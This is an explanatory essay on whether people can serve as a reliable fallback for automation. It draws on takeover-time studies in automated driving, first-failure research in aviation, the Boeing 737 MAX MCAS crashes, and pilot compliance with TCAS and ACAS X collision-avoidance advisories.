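The effect of a handheld device may be smaller than the table suggests. Using a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between studies, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a handheld device raises mean takeover time from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds in an urgent situation. Newer analyses found an effect in the same direction. Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, looked only at Level 3 automation and found that having to put something away lengthened takeover time by 0.63 standard deviations, compared with 0.33 for a visual task. *Non-driving-related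 tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, found that tasks occupying the eyes and mind slowed drivers, and did so more if they also occupied the hands.

The evidence on traffic and urgency is less consistent. Sekadakis, in *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, estimates that heavier traffic shortens takeover time and urgency lengthens it, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues define urgency partly by the time budget, whereas Sekadakis treats the budget as a separate factor. A safety argument that used a single coefficient from either model would depend on that model's treatment of urgency and time budget.

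### How many drivers are too slow?

An average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is little help in estimating how many drivers need more than seven. That estimate requires the spread among individual drivers in the same condition, but the standard deviation Zhang and colleagues report, 1.45 seconds, measures how much the 520 averages differ from one another.

Takeover times are usually skewed to the right, with a few people taking far longer than the rest. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. For a mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, its parameters are:

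σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) and μ = ln(*m*) − σ²/2

The share of drivers who take longer than a time *T* is then 1 − Φ((ln *T* − μ)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* lists means and standard deviations from earlier experiments. In one, young drivers who had been talking on the phone took over in dense traffic in 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. In another, young drivers who had been reading averaged 3.61 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. The shares below are illustrative calculations from those figures, not measurements.

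| Time since the request | Phone group yet to act | Reading group yet to act |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 33% | 33% |
| 5 s | 13% | 18% |
| 7 s | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| 10 s | 0.07% | 0.8% |

The average driver in either group meets the four-second deadline in the roadworks proof, but a third of drivers miss it. The groups are similar at four seconds, but by ten seconds the reading group has about 12 times as many drivers who have not acted as the other group. These estimates also depend on the choice of distribution, since a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put only 0.02% of the reading group beyond ten seconds.

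If the maneuver takes three seconds, drivers with a ten-second budget must act within seven, and 5% of the reading group would be too late. The remaining 95% would satisfy the 90% threshold for controllability class C2 in ISO 26262, but not the 99% threshold for C1.

Across 397 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and standard deviation of takeover time, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to widen the differences between drivers. If the two rise in proportion, so does every percentile. The reading group's 99th percentile is 9.6 seconds, about 2.7 times its mean. At that ratio, if months of uneventful trips slowed a car's owners by one second on average, the slowest 1% could need about 2.7 seconds more.

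Even this may be optimistic, because published averages leave out participants who never respond. So does a lognormal curve, in which everyone responds eventually. If one driver in 100 is asleep when the request comes and doesn't wake up, no time budget can bring the failure rate below 1%. Zhang and colleagues caution that their analysis can't establish how likely a crash is or what time budget is safe.

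### How much time should the car give?

Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds to take back control. Mercedes-Benz gives them ten, according to *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, and regulators set their own minimum transition periods. The studies compared in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, their recommendations exceed the typical takeover time by six seconds, which the review calls the takeover buffer.

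*Adaptive Time Budgets* examined the buffer in the simulator experiment with a collision seven seconds ahead. Fifty-seven people took over nine times each, and nobody crashed. Those who had a buffer of five to six seconds left after taking over were the most satisfied, felt almost no risk and braked most gently.

However, everyone received the same seven-second warning, so the drivers with five to six seconds left were those who had taken over within one to two seconds. They may have done well because they were skilled or because the road was quiet, since participants braked harder and felt less safe in denser traffic. The experiment shows that quick takeovers went well, but not that slow drivers would do equally well with a few more seconds.

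Participants did want more time. Their preferred time budget was roughly 6.1 seconds plus 0.86 times their takeover time, so someone who needed three seconds would have liked about 8.7. The paper proposes that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is more. This rule came 13% closer to participants' preferences than a fixed seven seconds, though no participant experienced it. Oddly, it gives a driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds a budget of 9.25 seconds, but gives one with a predicted time of 3.1 only 8.4.

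A more serious problem is that the rule helps slow drivers only if the car can identify them in advance. If the car predicted the average of 3.61 seconds for everyone in the reading group and added six seconds, about 1% of them would not have acted by the end of the 9.61-second time budget, according to the lognormal estimate.

Giving everyone more time has drawbacks. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, and the review suggests that outcomes improve as the time budget grows, then slowly worsen once it is longer than needed. This curve is a proposal and has no measured values yet. But drivers seem to use only a small part of any extra time. Sekadakis estimates that each additional second of budget lengthens mean takeover time by 0.11 seconds, so ten more seconds of warning would leave the average driver with about nine more to spare. In one experiment listed in the review,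 raising the budget from 3 to 15 seconds increased mean takeover time from 2.07 to only 3.08 seconds. This supports Zhang and colleagues' recommendation to invest in longer-range sensors, because new kinds of alert may save little time.

### Unable to respond, or in no hurry?

Drivers may take over slowly because they can't do it faster or because they see no need to. Zhang and colleagues favor the second explanation for much of the variation in takeover times. Drivers with more time may check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. Age also had no consistent effect. If takeover times mainly reflected physical limits, older drivers would probably take longer, because they have slower simple reactions.

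In *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now*, Ch, Fortier and colleagues (2024) observed drivers choosing whether to keep texting or take over. In two simulator experiments with 24 people each, participants texted on a handheld phone and then had either 10 or 30 seconds to take over. In the first experiment, drivers glanced at the road and went back to their phones in an estimated 11% of takeovers with 30 seconds, compared with 3% with 10 seconds. When drivers switched back and forth, they took over after 11.9 seconds on average, compared with 8.0 when they stopped texting for good. But they first looked at the road after 1.4 seconds instead of 7.3, so they had seen more of it before taking over.

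In the second experiment, participants played a guessing game by text, and those well into a round tended to finish it before driving. Ch and colleagues found no significant difference in lane keeping or speed control between the two ways of taking over, but the road was straight and had only one other car on it. They warn that finishing a task first can be dangerous, since people can't always tell how long it will take.

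Faster takeovers are not necessarily better. Sekadakis and Yannis's meta-analysis of 51 studies linked shorter takeover times to harsher acceleration and more variable lane position, according to a summary by NRSO, a road safety observatory in Athens. Urgent situations could make drivers both take over faster and accelerate more harshly. In an experiment in Sekadakis's dissertation, however, a clearer interface helped drivers notice the request sooner, and they then took longer to take over and had fewer close encounters.

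Even a motivated driver needs time to put down a phone, and someone who has been asleep may need time to understand what is happening. Giving the same drivers a shorter time budget tests whether the slow ones can respond faster. Any who don't speed up must count as failures at the shorter budget in the safety argument.

The reading group in the calculation was under little time pressure, so its slowest drivers might respond faster in an emergency. The 5% at seven seconds would then be too pessimistic. But willingness to respond could also change with experience, since an owner who has learned that requests always come early has a reason to keep reading before taking over.

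### When the car gives no warning

In a silent failure, the automation stops working properly without issuing a takeover request. The driver can't respond until something looks or feels wrong, and by then part of the time budget has gone.

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* classifies silent failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. The study tested a wide range of these times because repeating only a few failures could have taught participants what to expect. It tested them with and without an additional mental task.

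Zhang and colleagues' figure of 0.58 seconds probably understates the benefit of a takeover request, because it comes only from drivers who intervened. Drivers who never notice a failure have no takeover time to include.

A takeover request that comes very late is of little use. In the tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two real cars drifted out of their lanes at the limits of their automation, one 0.56 seconds after issuing its request and the other 0.47 seconds after. The paper compares these times with the 2.72-second average, which it describes as the generally accepted minimum for a safe takeover. Many drivers need longer than the average, so it is a poor minimum, but either car would have left its lane well before even an average driver responded.

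Drivers at Level 2 do catch some failures unprompted. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found that in 323 of them the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of those cases, that vehicle was visible on video, but the recorded signals omitted it, showed it late or did not match it. The recordings don't show which part of the system was responsible. If the automation had not detected the vehicle, it would have had no basis for requesting a takeover. Because every clip in the dataset contains a takeover, the dataset can't show how often drivers missed a failure altogether.

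## Do takeover experiments predict the first real failure?

Many takeover experiments test the same person repeatedly. In the time-budget experiment, for example, 57 people took over nine times each, and after the first request they knew what the next would sound like and roughly what they would have to do. A car owner whose automation first fails after six months of use has not had that practice. Human-factors researchers describe a first-failure effect, in which people respond worse to the first unexpected automation failure than to later ones. If the effect is large, averages over repeated trials will overstate the reliability of a human fallback.

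### One first response per person

In a 30-minute flight simulation described in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), the automation failed only once. People who were also tracking a target and managing fuel noticed this failure less reliably than they noticed engine malfunctions when monitoring without automation. More of them caught it when it happened in the first 10 minutes than when it happened in the last 10. People who had only the engine to watch did equally well early and late.

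An experiment with one failure can't show whether people would have handled a second one better. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) pooled 26 papers, mostly on flight simulators, to compare first and later events. The pilots faced rare events that nobody had warned them about, such as another aircraft on the runway. They missed many of these events, even though all were clearly visible.

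| Where the event appeared | Missed, first event | Missed, later events |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 48% | 29% |
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| On the instrument panel | 41% | 41% |

Hooey and colleagues suggest that the instrument-panel events show no difference because pilots already expect them from real flying. If so, the first-failure effect depends more on expectation than on practice.

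Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*, report the same 50% and 23% for events outside the window. They classed an event as truly surprising if, for example, it came on the last landing of a series without failures, and as merely unexpected if a different system had failed earlier. So one failure may make pilots more alert to failures of other kinds. But the two papers share authors and data, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Their results for location also conflict. Hooey and colleagues found that pilots missed fewer events outside the window than on the panel (29% against 39%), while Wickens and colleagues found that they missed more (55% against 19%). The exact rates evidently depend on which studies are pooled.

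Averaging repeated trials hides the driver's first response time. Suppose a driver is one second faster from the second takeover onward, in line with the average gain in the main takeover-time meta-analysis. The average over *n* takeovers is then (*n* − 1)/*n* seconds shorter than the first. With nine takeovers the difference is 0.89 seconds, or about 25 metres at 100 km/h, which is more than the 19-metre margin in the roadworks proof. Some of the gain may come from getting used to the simulator, which would not apply to an owner in a familiar car.

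The same is true of miss rates. If each pilot faced 10 events outside the window, with a 50% chance of missing the first and a 23% chance of missing each of the others, the average miss rate would be about 26%. More trials per pilot would make that average more precise but would not tell the experimenter more about first responses, because each pilot has only one.

### Crashing with eyes on the obstacle

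Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 drivers in three experiments on a test track. The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for about 30 minutes while following another car. That car then suddenly left the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag. In two of the experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%, 95% confidence interval about 19% to 39%) hit the object while looking at it.

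The drivers had been told what to expect of the system. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the same 76 people and gives more detail on their preparation. Sixteen received written instructions and 60 had classroom training. The researchers told them to supervise continuously and gave examples of situations in which they would need to act, including objects in the lane. During the drive, a researcher in the back seat triggered reminders whenever a driver looked away too long or too often. A safety driver, also in the back seat, stood in for a finished automated system, a method called a Wizard of Oz study.

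The drivers also had some time to react. The test car was travelling at up to 70 km/h, and the object first came into view about 11 seconds before the car would reach it. The car ahead then hid the object again, and moved aside when about three seconds remained. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

Pipkorn and colleagues' counts show how crashes varied between groups:

| Group | Crashed |
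|---|---|
| Required to keep hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Not required to | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Stationary car | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| Garbage bag | 13 of 46 (28%) |
| High trust that the car would handle the situation | 21 of 46 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 0 of 4 |
| Low trust | 0 of 26 |

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel had no clear effect on crashes and did not make them steer earlier. Pipkorn and colleagues note that holding the wheel might still help a driver correct a sudden steering fault by reflex. But an obstacle ahead requires a decision. Of the drivers who crashed, a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked.

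The difference between low-trust and high-trust drivers was much larger. Low-trust drivers typically began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.1 seconds for high-trust drivers. Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay through looming, the rapid growth of an object's image as it gets closer. A driver who expects the car to brake may accept more looming before acting, and the car is already close to the object by the time it is clear that it won't brake. In an earlier analysis that they cite, 95% of drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act.

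However, the drivers rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their answers. None of the 26 low-trust drivers crashed, but with so few drivers, the true crash rate for this group could still be as high as 11%. Failure to understand what was in plain view also doesn't fully explain the crashes. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour, which may have left them less ready to judge what they saw.

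A 72% success rate would put this event in controllability class C3, even though the drivers had received instructions and reminders that many owners never get. This result undermines any safety argument that uses where drivers are looking to infer that they are ready to act.

### Waiting to see what the car will do

*Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) reports an American experiment that tested whether more accurate expectations would help. In it, 96 people drove a modified Infiniti with Level 2 automation. The researchers set the car's steering assistance to high or low capability and independently trained each driver to expect high or low capability, so the training matched the car for some drivers and not for others.

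Participants drove on public roads and then completed 12 trials on a test track, sometimes while texting or watching a video. In the seventh trial, either the car drifted out of its lane or a slower vehicle appeared from behind the one ahead. Neither the drivers' training nor the car's capability affected response times. But drivers trained to expect high capability took their hands off the wheel more often on public roads, regardless of the car's actual capability.

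When the slower vehicle appeared, several drivers looked at it and didn't brake. They told the researchers they wanted to "see what the car would do." The car's adaptive cruise control could slow for that vehicle, so waiting was less reckless than it sounds. In the Swedish experiments, waiting would have ended in a crash. A driver who has seen the car brake many times may not know whether it will brake this time.

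After the surprise, Russell and colleagues' participants spent more time with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but their stated trust did not change significantly. They would therefore have been more watchful before a second surprise, and a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the change.

### What happens outside the laboratory

Participants in an experiment usually suspect that something will happen. On a test track, with cameras in the car and an observer in the back, they have more reason to stay alert than a commuter does, which probably makes the results too favorable. The absence of danger may have the opposite effect, since people have less reason to swerve if they believe nobody can get hurt. In the Swedish experiment, drivers hit an inflatable car about as often as a garbage bag, which suggests that the crashes weren't due to drivers reasonably choosing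 to run over the bag.

The sessions are also short. Thirty minutes of faultless driving led to crashes in the experiment by Victor and colleagues, but that experiment doesn't show whether six months would lead to more or fewer. Samples can be narrow too. Russell and colleagues recruited people aged 24 to 54 from around one town in Virginia, which left out the youngest and oldest drivers. Many of the flight studies tested pilots flying alone, and Hooey and colleagues expect two pilots to miss fewer events.

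A further difficulty is that most takeover experiments use simulators. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, count only three road studies and two test-track studies among the 129 in the main takeover-time meta-analysis. They ask whether the results have relative validity rather than absolute validity. A simulator has relative validity if it correctly shows, say, that holding a phone delays takeover, and absolute validity if the takeover times in seconds are also right. Relative validity is enough for a designer comparing two warning sounds, but claiming in a safety argument that drivers will brake within four seconds requires absolute validity.

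Researchers disagree about whether a more realistic simulator changes the results. The main meta-analysis found no significant effect of simulator fidelity on mean takeover time. A review of 36 simulator studies found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in low-fidelity simulators, but those experiments also tended to be simpler and to omit secondary tasks. Participants in low-fidelity simulators also tend to be younger, according to Martens and Zhang. Because of these differences, neither finding isolates the effect of the simulator itself. Even if low- and high-fidelity simulators produced the same results, those results could still differ from what happens on a real road.

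### Takeovers on public roads

Recordings from ordinary driving avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but they contain few first failures. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers, an average of 45 each. At most 364 of these, or 2.2%, can be a driver's first takeover, and even those may not have involved a failure.

Most takeovers in the recordings were also far from emergencies. Among takeovers in which the car was closing on a vehicle ahead, the median minimum time to collision was 12.8 seconds in the five seconds before the automation switched off and 8.7 seconds in the five seconds after. In the Swedish experiments, drivers had about three seconds once the car ahead moved aside. In the 323 more dangerous cases in which the car was closing rapidly, the median after takeover was 2.5 seconds. But Wang and Zhou's safety-critical set has only 749 cases, fewer than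 one for every 20 clips.

Drivers usually chose when to intervene. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, they began to act before the automation disengaged, though typically by less than a tenth of a second. A driver who takes over because the traffic ahead looks awkward has already noticed and understood the problem, which is harder to do when a failure is unexpected. Success in such cases is therefore weak evidence that a driver who is waiting for the car to brake would also succeed.

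Routine takeovers can also make drivers look worse than they are. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which noncritical takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and the slowest drivers may have been in no hurry. Pooling routine and critical takeovers won't produce a cautious estimate, because the errors can either overstate or understate drivers' ability.

A manufacturer with many cars on the road could collect data on real first failures. Suppose 10,000 owners each use the automation for an hour a day, and it fails once per 10,000 hours. The fleet would have about one failure a day, nearly all of them the driver's first, and would reach the 299 needed to test a claim of class C1 in about 10 months. The manufacturer would have to find the failures that drivers missed as well as those they caught, which is hard when the car doesn't detect its own failure. Gathering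 the evidence this way would also put customers and everyone around them at risk.

### What counts as a failure?

The automation in the Swedish experiments was not designed to handle the obstacle, and the researchers had told the drivers so. Pipkorn and colleagues call this a system limitation rather than a silent failure. None of the 21 crashes followed an "automation failure" if that term means only a malfunction.

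Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson opened a debate about the term "automation failure" with *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argue that definitions that are too narrow or too broad limit what models of human performance can explain. They review three aviation events that don't fit a narrow definition, and propose a taxonomy of failures and related problems. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Chiou doubts that researchers need an agreed classification to make progress. She asks, for instance, whether a "systemic automation failure" is a failure of the automation or of an organization that didn't test for the situation. She still thinks a taxonomy, preferably one whose labels can overlap, could help testers find hazards.

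*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) focuses on what the crew can see. Pilots need to understand the state of the automation both when it fails and when it works as designed but still contributes to a safety event. This focus is probably the more useful starting point for a human fallback, who has to act in either case. A car's safety argument could list every situation in which the driver must intervene and note whether the cause is a fault, a known limitation or a confusing display.

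The type of event matters when applying a result to a new system. In *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (2016), de Winter, Stanton and colleagues gave simulator drivers an event about every three minutes. Drivers responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car, but often failed to react when the automation switched off at low speed. Even frequent practice with failures did not make them notice one that had little visible effect. De Winter and colleagues defend the high event rate by arguing that the automation of the time often reached its limits. The test is fair for a system that fails every few minutes but can't represent one that fails every few years.

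Researchers also dispute whether laboratory findings apply to skilled work. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and challenged the lumberjack effect, in which more automation makes failures harder to handle. Other researchers replied that the study's limitations called for a more cautious conclusion and further research. A safety argument should therefore have evidence from the kind of people it relies on, whether they are expert operators or car owners.

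### A test that a safety argument could cite

A convincing experiment would recruit people from the full range of customers who have used the system for months in their own cars, at the product's real failure rate. The stated purpose of the visit would not hint at a failure, provided that an ethics board approved the deception and the researchers explained it afterwards. Each participant would face one failure on a closed track, chosen from the situations listed in the safety argument. If that argument relies on drivers to catch failures that come without a warning, some participants would face those.

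The outcome would be whether the driver avoided harm, and anyone who never responded would count as a failure. Takeover time would help explain that outcome but could not replace it as the measure. A simulator could replace the track for events too dangerous to stage there, but only after tests of the same event in both settings had produced similar distributions of responses, including similar numbers of people who did nothing.

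The researchers would also need a comparison group of new users, because the safety argument depends on whether experience changes the response. Suppose 28% of new users crash, as in the Swedish experiments, and 40% of six-month owners do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment would need about 240 people in each group, compared with the 76 people behind Victor and colleagues' crash figure.

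## Do pilots respond as certified aircraft systems assume?

In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, the crews did not respond to a failure as the aircraft's safety assessment had assumed. The crashes killed 346 people. This happened even though airline pilots should be a better human fallback than car owners, since they train for failures in simulators, fly in pairs and have written procedures for emergencies.

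### What Boeing assumed

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found that these engines pushed the nose up in some conditions when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Its remedy included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by tilting the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. In the original design, a high angle-of-attack reading from a single sensor could activate MCAS while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

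Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic." The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the basis for that rating in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would immediately relieve the force on the controls and follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing used them for all its models.

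The NTSB's account gives no pilot response time in seconds, and the FAA guidance it quotes refers only to "immediate action." That is hard to test, because people can disagree about whether a three-second delay is immediate. Boeing's assumption about pilots was also less visible than it would be in a car's safety assessment, because ISO 26262 rates controllability separately, whereas Boeing included the assumption in the severity rating. Someone who saw only the rating "major" couldn't tell how much worse the hazard would be if the pilots responded late.

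Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond to MCAS. Its engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and noticed the nose dropping. But the engineers didn't simulate a faulty sensor, which would have set off other alerts at the same time.

### What the crews faced

On both accident flights, and on the Lion Air flight just before the first accident, one angle-of-attack sensor gave a false high reading. This reading activated MCAS and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, which triggered further alerts.

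| Flight | Difference between the two sensors | Crew's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | About 20° | Countered several nose-down movements, then switched off electric trim | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | 189 killed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | About 59° | Countered two movements, the first only partly, then switched off electric trim | 157 killed |

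For six minutes, the crew of Lion Air 610 faced a new nose-down movement about every 18 seconds. They kept countering each movement but did not perform the runaway stabilizer procedure, which would have stopped the movements.

The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required, but by then the stabilizer was pushing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling back on the control column to stay level. The flight data suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before impact. The crew made two brief nose-up inputs, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. The FAA had issued an emergency directive four months earlier telling pilots to switch off the trim and leave it off, so a clearer procedure did not prevent the second crash.

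On each of the three flights, a single faulty sensor caused both the hazard and distractions that made recovery less likely. Boeing's simulator test had reproduced the hazard without the distractions.

Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would." The NTSB emphasizes the number of alerts rather than complacency, so the assumption was wrong from the start, not undermined by long use of the aircraft.

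The weakness in the method was known by 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry found no available way to evaluate the probability of human error in operating a particular design. In 2019, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers reconsider every airliner safety assessment that relied on immediate pilot action, taking into account all the alerts a failure could cause. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and to require systems that help crews identify the most urgent action. The NTSB compared the MAX crashes with the 2009 loss of Air France 447, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the problem.

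A panel of international aviation authorities also criticized the FAA, finding that it knew too little about MCAS to properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying it, according to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA Boeing Max Certification Report* (2019). The panel also described "undue pressures" on Boeing staff who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the alerting systems of future airliner designs to help crews prioritize corrective actions.

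### Seconds and feet in collision avoidance

Systems that prevent mid-air collisions also depend on pilots, but their designers have quantified the pilots' response. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) explains that a traffic advisory first alerts the crew to another aircraft. If the threat grows, a resolution advisory instructs them to climb, descend, level off or avoid certain vertical speeds. TCAS II issues resolution advisories 15 to 35 seconds before the projected closest approach, depending on altitude. If both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate so that, for example, one crew climbs while the other descends.

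ACAS X, the FAA's newer family of systems, gives pilots much the same instructions but chooses them using a large precomputed table that balances the risk of a collision against the disruption of an alert.

The standard pilot model assumes that pilots respond within five seconds with an acceleration of 0.25 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If an advisory becomes more urgent, ACAS X assumes that they respond to the new instruction within three seconds at a third of g.

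Suppose an aircraft is flying level when its pilot receives an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. If the pilot responds after *d* seconds, accelerates upward at *a* and then holds the climb rate *v*, the height gained by time *T* is:

*h* = *v*(*T* − *d*) − *v*²/(2*a*)

A quarter of g is 8.04 feet per second squared, so the last term is 39 feet. The formula applies once the aircraft has reached its climb rate, about 3.1 seconds after the pilot responds. In the last row below, the pilot mistakenly starts to descend at five seconds, with the same acceleration and target speed, and reverses at ten seconds.

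| Response | Height gained after 15 s | Height gained after 25 s |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 336 ft | 586 ft |
| After 5 s, as assumed | 211 ft | 461 ft |
| After 10 s | 86 ft | 336 ft |
| Wrong way at 5 s, corrected at 10 s | −111 ft | 133 ft |

Each second of delay in climbing reduces the vertical separation by 25 feet, and starting in the wrong direction reduces it further. Suppose the other aircraft is flying level, 100 feet lower, and passes after 15 seconds. The standard pilot clears it by 311 feet, just within the 300 to 700 feet that the FAA says these advisories aim for. A pilot who waits ten seconds clears it by 186 feet, and one who first descends during that time passes 11 feet below it, about 200 feet lower than the pilot who only waited. In practice, the system might strengthen or reverse the instruction before the aircraft pass.

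Prompt responses are of little use if the two crews follow conflicting instructions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal et al., 2016) attributes the accident to conflicting advice from TCAS and air traffic control. One crew descended as TCAS instructed. The other crew descended as the controller instructed, although their TCAS called for a climb. Two aircraft that descend at the same rate gain no vertical separation. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, requires crews to follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

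### How often do pilots comply?

Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, has used radar recordings to measure how pilots respond to resolution advisories. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, from a year of flights in busy European airspace. Pilots followed 38% of advisories correctly and maneuvered in the opposite direction in 34% of cases, according to results from the study's first edition that the international federations of pilots and controllers cite in *TCAS Needs Your Help!* (2020).

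Those figures partly reflect how early the analysts checked. They judged compliance eight seconds after the advisory, but the standard pilot in a level aircraft needs 8.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when told to descend would still be climbing at about 550 feet per minute after eight seconds, even if its pilot responded exactly as assumed. On radar, that could look like a maneuver in the wrong direction.

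Michalski and Drozdowski therefore also checked at 12 and 16 seconds, and added a second method that allows for reaction time and limited acceleration. Compliance was much better at 12 seconds, but pilots still didn't fly almost a third of advisories correctly. The timing of the checks doesn't explain all of the noncompliance, because pilots often failed to follow instructions to climb or descend regardless of how long the instructions lasted. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with those instructions never exceeded 30% and that opposite reactions reached 22%.

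Pilots get little practice with real advisories. The recordings cover more than nine million flight hours and contain 1,256 initial resolution advisories, about one per 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every ten years. Many of the recorded responses may therefore be the pilot's first outside a simulator, so the first-failure effect may explain some of the poor compliance.

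The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Some may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they had enough room. Airline crews generally complied better than cargo, military and business-jet crews, perhaps because of differences in training or in the situations they met. Eurocontrol also concedes that the study is poorly suited to determining directly whether poor compliance reduces safety. But vertical separation increased when pilots followed advisories correctly and decreased when they did not, as the designers would expect.

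### What the ACAS X proof covers

For each type of ACAS X advisory, Jeannin and colleagues worked out a safe region, a set of relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a near mid-air collision. ACAS X's designers define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The team then proved that these regions are safe using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining discrete decisions with continuous motion.

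In their model, a compliant pilot starts responding within the permitted delay and accelerates at least as hard as the model requires until the aircraft reaches the instructed vertical speed. The pilot may climb faster than instructed. During the delay, the aircraft may accelerate the wrong way, up to a stated limit. The proof therefore covers a wide range of responses, but not a pilot who is still accelerating the wrong way after the delay. It also assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at a constant speed.

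The pilot's response delay is a parameter in the proof. If radar data showed that pilots needed eight seconds, engineers could enter eight and get a smaller safe region without proving the theorem again. However, no delay value would cover a pilot who ignores the advisory.

Jeannin and colleagues also measured how much the pilot's response matters, by checking ACAS X's own table. For one comparison, they examined about 196 billion combinations of position, speed and direction in which no advisory was already active. In some of these, the proof could not show that any available advisory would be safe if followed indefinitely:

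| Pilot's delay | Almost no vertical acceleration during the delay | Up to half of g, in the worst direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.42 billion | 10.42 billion |
| 5 seconds | 10.96 billion | 13.46 billion |

Delay alone adds about 5% to the number of unresolved combinations. The increase is 29% if the test also allows for a strong movement in the wrong direction during that delay. Jeannin and colleagues caution that such a strong movement may be unrealistic, and some combinations may rarely occur in flight. The test is also conservative, so an unresolved combination will not necessarily end in a collision. The table therefore does not measure the increase in collision risk, but it suggests that the direction of an early response matters at least as much as its speed.

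The comparison also found cases where following an advisory would cause the problem. In one, an aircraft climbs at 1,980 feet per minute toward another that is 600 feet higher and descending. If both continue, the first will pass about 560 feet above the second. The version of ACAS X under study issued a "do not climb" advisory, and a pilot who followed it immediately would level off in the other aircraft's path unless a later advisory corrected it. The development team had independently found the same behavior and was already addressing it. Ignoring an advisory therefore does not always make things worse, though pilots can rarely know in time which advisories are wrong.

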